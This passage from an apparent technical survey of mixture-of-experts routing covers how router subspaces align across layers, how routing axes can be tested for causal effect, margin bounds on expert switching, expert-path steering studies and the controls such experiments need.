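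|---|---|
| Aligned coordinates, shared rule | 0.007 |
| Aligned coordinates, no change | 0.014 |
| Rotations shuffled between layers, shared rule | 0.101 |
| Raw coordinates, shared rule | 0.112 |
| Random subspace of equal rank, shared rule | 0.150 |

A loss increase of 0.007 raises perplexity by about 0.7%, and an increase of 0.112 raises it by about 12%. This is good evidence that the alignment preserves information used to select experts, at least over a short stretch of this model.

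The shared rule helps less elsewhere. At layers 8 and 9 of OLMoE, assuming no change gave a damage of 0.0375, and the rule reduced it to 0.0316. Over ten layers of Phi, the rule reduced the damage from 0.322 to 0.302, which still means about 35% higher perplexity. The rule was better on all three samples in both models, but these blocks came from an initial screening of many, so other blocks may benefit less. In the IBM model, the rule was not consistently better than assuming no change.

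The router selects the same experts if the prediction error in every centred logit is less than half the routing margin. Carried states will therefore misroute tokens near a boundary first.

Two attempts to exploit the shared structure failed. Averaging or sharing router weights across layers badly damaged the models, and skipping several routers in a row caused errors to accumulate quickly. Aligned states do not make the experts interchangeable. Sharing can work if a model trains with it from the start, so that its experts develop around the shared router. Gu and colleagues used one router for each block of four layers and reached a perplexity of 12.29, compared with 12.91 for separate routers.

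### Comparing axes across layers and models

Within one model, the simplest approach is to refit the axis at each layer on the same training prompts and compare *d′* on the same held-out prompts. This needs no alignment between layers and shows where the routers separate the groups. To check whether two layers use the same axis, an analyst can fit the rotations on ordinary unlabelled text, use them to map the first layer's axis to the second layer, and test it there without refitting.

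Suppose a language axis from layer 12, carried to layer 13, gives *d′* = 1.9 there, while an axis refitted at layer 13 gives 2.2 and one carried by random rotations gives about 0.3. The two routers then distinguish the languages in matching ways. If the carried axis instead gives only 0.4, layer 13 still separates the languages, but along an axis that the alignment does not connect with the layer 12 axis. A useful further check is to correlate the prompts' scores on the axes fitted at each layer, separately within each language because the difference between languages would produce a correlation by itself.

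Comparing axes across different models adds further difficulties. Their tokenisers divide text differently, so the comparison has to use averages over words or whole prompts. Their control subspaces also have different numbers of dimensions. Experts with the same number in two models do not correspond either, so *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) has to align independently trained models before connecting their weights.

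In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) aligned the hidden states of five small language models that have no experts. They reduced each model's hidden states to 100 principal components and rotated them into a shared space. To test the alignment, they used one model's vector for a held-out text to pick out the same text among 32 vectors from another model. This succeeded 91% to 93% of the time at the final layer but only 26% to 40% of the time in the middle layers, where a separate linear map for each pair of models reached 56% to 67%. Since many routing axes come from middle layers, a shared rotation between models may miss a correspondence that a more flexible map would find.

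The same study also shows how a shared space can be misread. A question's position in the space seemed to predict whether one of the models, Pythia, would answer it correctly. The outcome was the same for 90% of nearest neighbours, against 50% by chance. But Pythia had failed all 24 arithmetic questions and correctly answered 21 of 24 factual ones, so position mostly reflected the type of question. Among factual questions alone, the figure was 83% against 77% by chance, a difference that was not significant. An axis that appears to transfer between models needs the same check within each topic, with the axis refitted in every model and *d′* measured on the same held-out prompts.

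## Testing whether an axis changes what the model does

If an axis carries over from one layer to the next, several routers respond to the same distinction. The distinction may still have no effect on what the model writes. To show that it does, a researcher has to establish three claims:

1. Two groups of inputs have different scores on the axis.
2. Moving a token along the axis changes which experts process it.
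3. That change of experts changes the model's output.

A high *d′* on held-out prompts supports only the first claim, because the groups may differ only along directions that don't affect the router. The second claim can hold without the third, for example if the old and new experts produce similar outputs.

*A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) tests only the second claim. Its routers take a separate routing state as input, along with the hidden state. The test reduces the routing state's contribution to one router's logits in steps, down to zero, and counts how often the two selected experts change. The rest of the model never runs with the new selection, so the count doesn't measure changes in the output.

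### Separating the router's input from the experts' input

The obvious way to test an axis is to add a multiple of it to the hidden state and see whether the output changes. Ye and colleagues suggest steering the choice of experts by editing the router-visible part of the hidden state in this way, but they leave open how such edits affect the model's behaviour.

The experts process the same vector as the router, including the part visible to the router. An edit therefore changes both which experts run and what they receive, so a change in the output could come from either. By removing router directions from the experts' inputs, Ahrac and colleagues showed that changing what the experts receive does affect the output.

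A four-cell design separates the two effects by choosing separately whether the router and the experts receive the original or the edited vector. For example, an edit might move the toy token from (3, 1, 5) to (1, 3, 5), which changes its logits from 6, 2 and 4 to 2, 6 and 4. In this example, expert 1 adds the first coordinate of its input to an answer's score, and expert 2 adds the second.

| Router receives | Experts receive | Expert chosen | Answer score |
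|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 1 | 3 |
| Edited | Original | 2 | 1 |
| Original | Edited | 1 | 1 |
| Edited | Edited | 2 | 3 |

Changing only the routing lowers the score by 2, and so does changing only the experts' input. The ordinary edit, in the last row, changes both and leaves the score at 3, so it seems to have no effect. Switching to expert 2 lowers the score by 2 when the experts receive the original input but raises it by 2 when they receive the edited one. Because the effect of routing depends on the experts' input, a study should report all four cells.

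The model's running state should stay the same in every cell, because an edit to it would also bypass the experts and reach later layers directly. An easy way to change only the router's input is to add *Wv* to the logits, which has the same effect as giving the router *h* + *v* while the experts still receive *h*. The RARE method of Zhang and colleagues does nearly the opposite, giving the experts edited states while keeping the routing mostly unchanged. It raised the success rate of factual edits from 16.8% to 96.3%.

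### How far a token can move before its experts change

Labzin and colleagues prove that the router selects the same experts if every centred logit changes by less than half the routing margin *m*. A selected expert's logit starts at least *m* above any unselected expert's, so changing each by less than *m*/2 cannot reverse their order.

To turn this into a distance in hidden-state space, note that a step of length *s* changes an expert's centred logit by at most *s* times the length of its row in *W̃*. The selection therefore cannot change if

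*s* < *m* / (2 × the length of the longest row of *W̃*)

The toy token has a margin of 2, and the longest centred row, (1, −1, 0), has length √2. The bound therefore guarantees the selection up to a distance of 2/(2√2) = 0.71. The table shows what happens when the token moves against the control direction, towards (−1, 1, 0):

| Distance | Hidden state | Logits | Expert chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
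| 0 | (3, 1, 5) | 6, 2, 4 | 1 |
| 0.71 | (2.5, 1.5, 5) | 5, 3, 4 | 1 |
| 1.41 | (2, 2, 5) | 4, 4, 4 | Tie |
| 2.12 | (1.5, 2.5, 5) | 3, 5, 4 | 2 |

Expert 1 stays selected up to a distance of 1.41, twice the guaranteed distance. The bound allows for the closest rival's logit to rise as fast as the selected expert's logit falls, but the closest rival here is expert 3, whose logit doesn't change.

The exact distance to the nearest change in expert selection is the smallest distance over all pairs of one selected and one unselected expert. Each pair's distance is the gap between their logits divided by the length of the difference between their router rows. In the toy router, expert 3 gives 2/√2 and expert 2 gives 4/√8, both about 1.41. Qwen3-30B-A3B has eight selected and 120 unselected experts, so this takes 960 comparisons per token and layer.

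A step longer than the guaranteed distance may or may not change the selection. A step of fixed length along a control axis changes the selection for tokens with small margins but not for others, so a study should report the share of tokens whose experts changed.

The gate weights can change even when the router selects the same experts. In the toy router with *k* = 2, a move of 0.71 leaves experts 1 and 3 selected but changes their weights from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.73 and 0.27.

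### Forcing tokens onto an expert path

The most direct test of the third claim comes from Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, who changed only the router's logits in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Their method has three steps:

1. Choose tokens that clearly express a concept, such as "prayer" and "scripture" for religion, and record each token's top-ranked expert at every layer.
2. At each layer, take the most common of these experts as the target. Together, the targets form a path.
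3. While the model writes, add 8 to the target's logit at layers 16 to 31. The router selects the other seven experts as usual.

Adding to one expert's logit moves a token along the axis that compares that expert with the average of all experts, so the method moves tokens along 16 routing axes, one per layer. The experts in the first steered layer receive the same input as they would without steering. Inputs to later layers change only because the routing changed in earlier ones.

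The control applied the same bias to a random path, made up of one randomly chosen expert per layer. Comparing the two paths shows whether an effect depends on the particular experts or would result from any strong disturbance.

The first experiment tested the format of the text, using Ye and colleagues' example of the colon. Athmaram and colleagues pushed colons in Python type annotations onto the clock-time path, this time at layers 8 to 39. The model then mostly wrote digits instead of Python types. Digits made up 79.2% of the text, 44 times the 1.8% for a random path. However, the random path suppressed digits, which made up 8.7% of the unmodified model's text, so the increase over the unmodified model was about ninefold. The output was also not a sensible clock time, with one continuation reading "188108824081".

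In the second experiment, which concerned topics, the team built a religion path from Chinese tokens and measured the probability of English religion words after 60 neutral prompts, such as "Let me tell you about". They used two languages so that the path couldn't simply repeat the words used to build it. The English words were 7.1 times as likely with the religion path as with a random path, and words on a second list, not used to build the path, were 12.4 times as likely. The religion path also had a larger effect than each of 30 different random paths.

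The absolute probabilities were small, rising from 0.12% to 0.83%. Their ratio suggests that the lower figure belongs to the random path. In a later test, also with 60 prompts, the unmodified model gave religion words a probability of 0.29%. If that baseline applies here, steering raised the probability about threefold.

Concept steering had little effect on the generated text. A money path made money words 3.6 times as probable as a random path did, but those words made up only about 1% of the text, no more than with the random path.

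### Why formats reach the text and concepts do not

Athmaram and colleagues propose that formats reinforce themselves. Once the model has written a digit, that digit becomes part of the context and makes another digit more likely. A religion word might not make the next word religious in the same way, so the model would go back to writing what it normally would.

They tested this by steering only some of the first 12 generated tokens, with 30 prompts:

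| Tokens steered | Share of digits in the text |
|---|---|
| None | 8.5% |
| First only | 21% |
| First four | 60% |
| All except the first four | 41% |
| All | 79% |

This supports self-reinforcement for digits. If tokens were equally long, and steering turned the first four into digits without affecting the other eight, the digit share would be about 39%. The observed share was 60%, so the model kept producing digits after the steering stopped.

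The experiment did not test concept words, and concept steering might fail for a simpler reason, which is that the first religion word rarely appears. At a probability of 0.83% per token, only about 15% of sampled 20-token continuations would contain a religion word. By contrast, in a test with the same layers and bias, the clock-time path gave its target tokens a probability of 45.7%. To separate the explanations, one could insert a religion word into the text and measure whether others follow.

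Six of the nine concepts tested could not be steered reliably, even at the level of probabilities: medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time. Religion and money responded strongly, and law weakly. Neither the distinctiveness nor the rarity of a concept's words explained the difference. Religion words seem unusually easy to promote, since the path for nature multiplied their odds by about five while lowering the probability of nature words. The religion path still had a specific effect, because it multiplied the odds of religion words by about 13.

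Steering could not change the language of the answer either. This is consistent with the blocking experiments in the same model, where the experts that controlled the answer's language were in late layers, outside the steered range.

### Separating the expert from its gate weight

A large bias both selects an expert and increases its gate weight. With a bias of 6, the clock-time target was already the top-ranked expert at every steered layer, but raising the bias to 8 still increased the probability of clock-time tokens from 13.9% to 45.7%. This further increase must come from gate weights. Top-ranked experts normally have a gate weight of about 0.42, while steered experts had about 0.96, which left almost nothing for the other seven.

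Athmaram and colleagues therefore set the religion expert's weight directly. At a weight of 0.42, religion words were 3.45 times as likely as in the unmodified model (95% interval 1.44 to 9.82), but the increase was not significant on the second word list. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. The model then scaled both weights up, turning 0.42 into 0.55, so even this test gave the expert more influence than usual.

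Random experts with the same weights did not raise the probability of religion words. Experts matched to the religion expert on how often they run or on the size of their output did not raise it either. So the effect depends on which expert is used, and that expert's weight determines how large the effect is.

On the same religion test, steering reached 3.2 times the random path in Qwen1.5-MoE, 1.3 times in OLMoE and 0.2 times in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Part of the difference comes from how the models weight their experts. OLMoE does not rescale the selected weights, so the bias raised their total from about 0.4 to 0.98. When the team kept the total at its normal level, format steering began to work in OLMoE, raising digits from 4% to 28% of the text, but religion words stayed slightly below their level in the unmodified model.

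These results don't show that the model normally needs these experts to write about religion. When the team removed one naturally selected religion expert at one layer, the probability of religion words fell 0.26 percentage points more than when they removed a comparable expert, but the interval for this difference (−0.62 to 0.04) includes zero. Other experts may have compensated, and the team has not yet tried removing a whole path.

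### Steering a cosine router

In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak report much larger effects in models with 76 to 84 million parameters. Each layer has 1,024 very simple experts, and each expert responds to one direction and writes along another. Like their anchor-based routers, the router in these models selects experts by cosine similarity. It compares a 64-dimensional projection of the hidden state with each expert's learned vector, called a centroid.

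The researchers steered the model by adding a target expert's centroid to the token's projection and rescaling the result to length 1. The experts still received the original hidden state. Steering towards an expert for words such as "before" and "after" raised the probability of time-related words by a median of 321% across 44 prompts, including prompts unrelated to time, such as "The recipe calls for". The probability rose for 98% of the prompts. Steering towards a geographic expert produced a smaller median increase of 56%.

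They also blocked single experts. Blocking the geographic expert lowered the probability of geographic words by 23%, and blocking a time expert lowered the probability of time-related words by 34%. Blocking random experts had no effect, but this control is weak because only about 12 of the 1,024 experts in a layer run for each token, so a random expert would usually not have been running. Blocking another active expert would be a fairer comparison.

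Adding a centroid moves the token relative to every expert in the layer, so steering towards two experts in the same layer creates interference. On one set of prompts, steering towards the time expert alone raised its words by 567%. The increase was only 41% when the researchers also steered towards a geographic expert in the same layer, but it was 513% when the second expert was one for numbers in a different layer.

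Ternovtsii and Bilak found that ordinary linear routers can also be steered, by adding a bias to one logit, so the word "enables" in the paper's title is too strong. In this comparison, time steering reached 107% with the cosine router and geographic steering reached 293% with the linear router. The two figures concern different categories, so they do not show which router is easier to steer.

They again see transparency as the advantage of cosine routing, but they identified many of their experts by the words that the experts' output vectors promote, and this method would also work with a linear router. It would be harder to use on larger experts under either router, because larger experts can write in many directions.

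### What other experts would have done

Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, measured how much the choice of experts matters for ordinary tokens, whereas steering studies push the model towards a chosen target. They used correct solutions that the model itself had written to mathematics problems. For each token, they sampled 32 alternative sets of experts at one layer. Each set was the same size as the original and was drawn from the 32 highest-scoring experts. They then ran the rest of the model and recorded the probability of the solution's next token.

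The table shows results for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with tokens grouped by the average probability under the alternatives:

| Average probability under alternatives | Share of tokens | Router's set was best | Probability with router's set | Probability with best set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 78.7% | 51.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 50–90% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| 50% or less | 6.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

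For most tokens, changing the experts barely affected the prediction. For the most uncertain tokens, the best set of experts raised the probability of the next token by 20.4 percentage points. The increase was 11.4 points at the first layer and 12.8 at a middle layer. At the last layer of three other models, it ranged from 11.8 to 24.9 points.

Yoon and colleagues conclude that the router chooses badly for uncertain tokens, but the gap exaggerates this. It compares the router's set with the best of 33, picked using the correct next token, which is unavailable to a router. The router's rank among the 33 is more informative. Its set was among the ten best for 36.7% of the uncertain tokens, compared with 30.3% expected if its rank were random, so the router did about as well as a typical alternative.

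They then retrained only the last layer's router, less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, to favour the better alternatives. Both Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b then solved a slightly larger share of competition problems at least once in several attempts. The gain could come from better use of the same experts, or from more varied answers, which would raise the chance that at least one attempt is correct.

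Researchers testing a routing axis should report its effects separately for tokens where the model is confident and tokens where it is uncertain, because a test on mostly predictable text could show no effect even if the axis matters when the model is uncertain.

### How later routers respond

Changing the experts used at one layer can change which experts later routers choose. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, measured this effect by replacing experts at two or three layers for the last token of 24 multiple-choice questions. They recorded how the reference answer's logit changed relative to its strongest competitor's. They ran each replacement twice, once with later routers choosing experts as usual and once with later experts fixed to the original choices.

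| | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Gemma4-26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|
| Replacements that changed later experts | 91.5% | 83.5% |
| Average size of effect, later routers free | 0.108 | 0.401 |
| Average size of effect, later experts fixed | 0.098 | 0.372 |
| Average difference between the two runs | 0.058 | 0.123 |

With later experts fixed, the average effect was 91% to 93% as large. But the two runs of the same replacement differed by 54% of the average effect in Qwen and 31% in Gemma. Later changes in routing strengthened some effects and weakened others, and these differences largely cancelled out in the average. The average therefore understates the contribution of later routing, and Xu and colleagues warn against reading the ratio as a contribution of only 7% to 9%.

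These changes also make gradients unreliable for predicting the effect of an intervention. A gradient describes the response to a very small step, but the output can jump when one expert replaces another. In Qwen, predictions from gradients and second derivatives at five points were off by 0.055 on average, about half the size of the average effect. Using 20 points barely helped, but the error fell to 0.0002 when the choice of later experts was held fixed. Adding an estimate of the later switches reduced the error by 22% to 63% across six combinations of model and question set. Running the edited model directly still took less computation, so we have little reason to rely on gradients when testing a few axes.

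### Controls for an intervention

The basic comparison for a step along an axis is a step of equal length in a random direction, which must lie in the control subspace. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, only about 6% of the squared length of a random hidden-state direction lies in that subspace, so a step in such a direction would change the logits far less than a step along the axis. The comparison step should also change the centred logits by the same amount as the axis step, because the router amplifies some directions more than others.

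The target and random paths should change the same number of experts. A random expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has only a 6% chance of already being among the eight selected, whereas a target expert may often be selected already, so a random path can disrupt the model more than the target path does. Choosing replacements that narrowly missed selection reduces this problem, and Xu and colleagues used the 16 highest-scoring unselected experts. The number of changed experts does not measure the effect, since two experts may produce similar outputs.

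Gate weights also need matching, preferably at values the model normally uses. Otherwise, an apparent effect of selecting an expert may come from giving it 96% of the weight.

Varying the strength of the intervention gives a dose-response curve. The effect should generally grow with strength, but it can jump when the router selects different experts. An effect that appears only at extreme strengths is weak evidence about how the model normally operates.

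Fluency checks show whether the model still works. One measure is how likely the steered text is under the unmodified model. In OLMoE, steered digit strings had an average loss of 5.9 per token (a perplexity of about 365) even with normal total gate weight, compared with 0.8 (a perplexity of 2.2) for the model's own text, so the unmodified model would almost never write such strings. Another check is accuracy on unrelated tasks. The case-splitting edit in *Beyond the Trace*, which reduced accuracy to zero, would fail this check.

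Finally, moving the opposite way along the axis should make the behaviour less common, and restoring the original experts while keeping the rest of the edit should remove whatever part of the effect came from routing. Blocking the experts in text where the model selects them naturally is a harder test, because other experts may take over. Ternovtsii and Bilak's small models passed this test for two categories of words, but the single-expert removals in Qwen3-30B-A3B gave no clear result.
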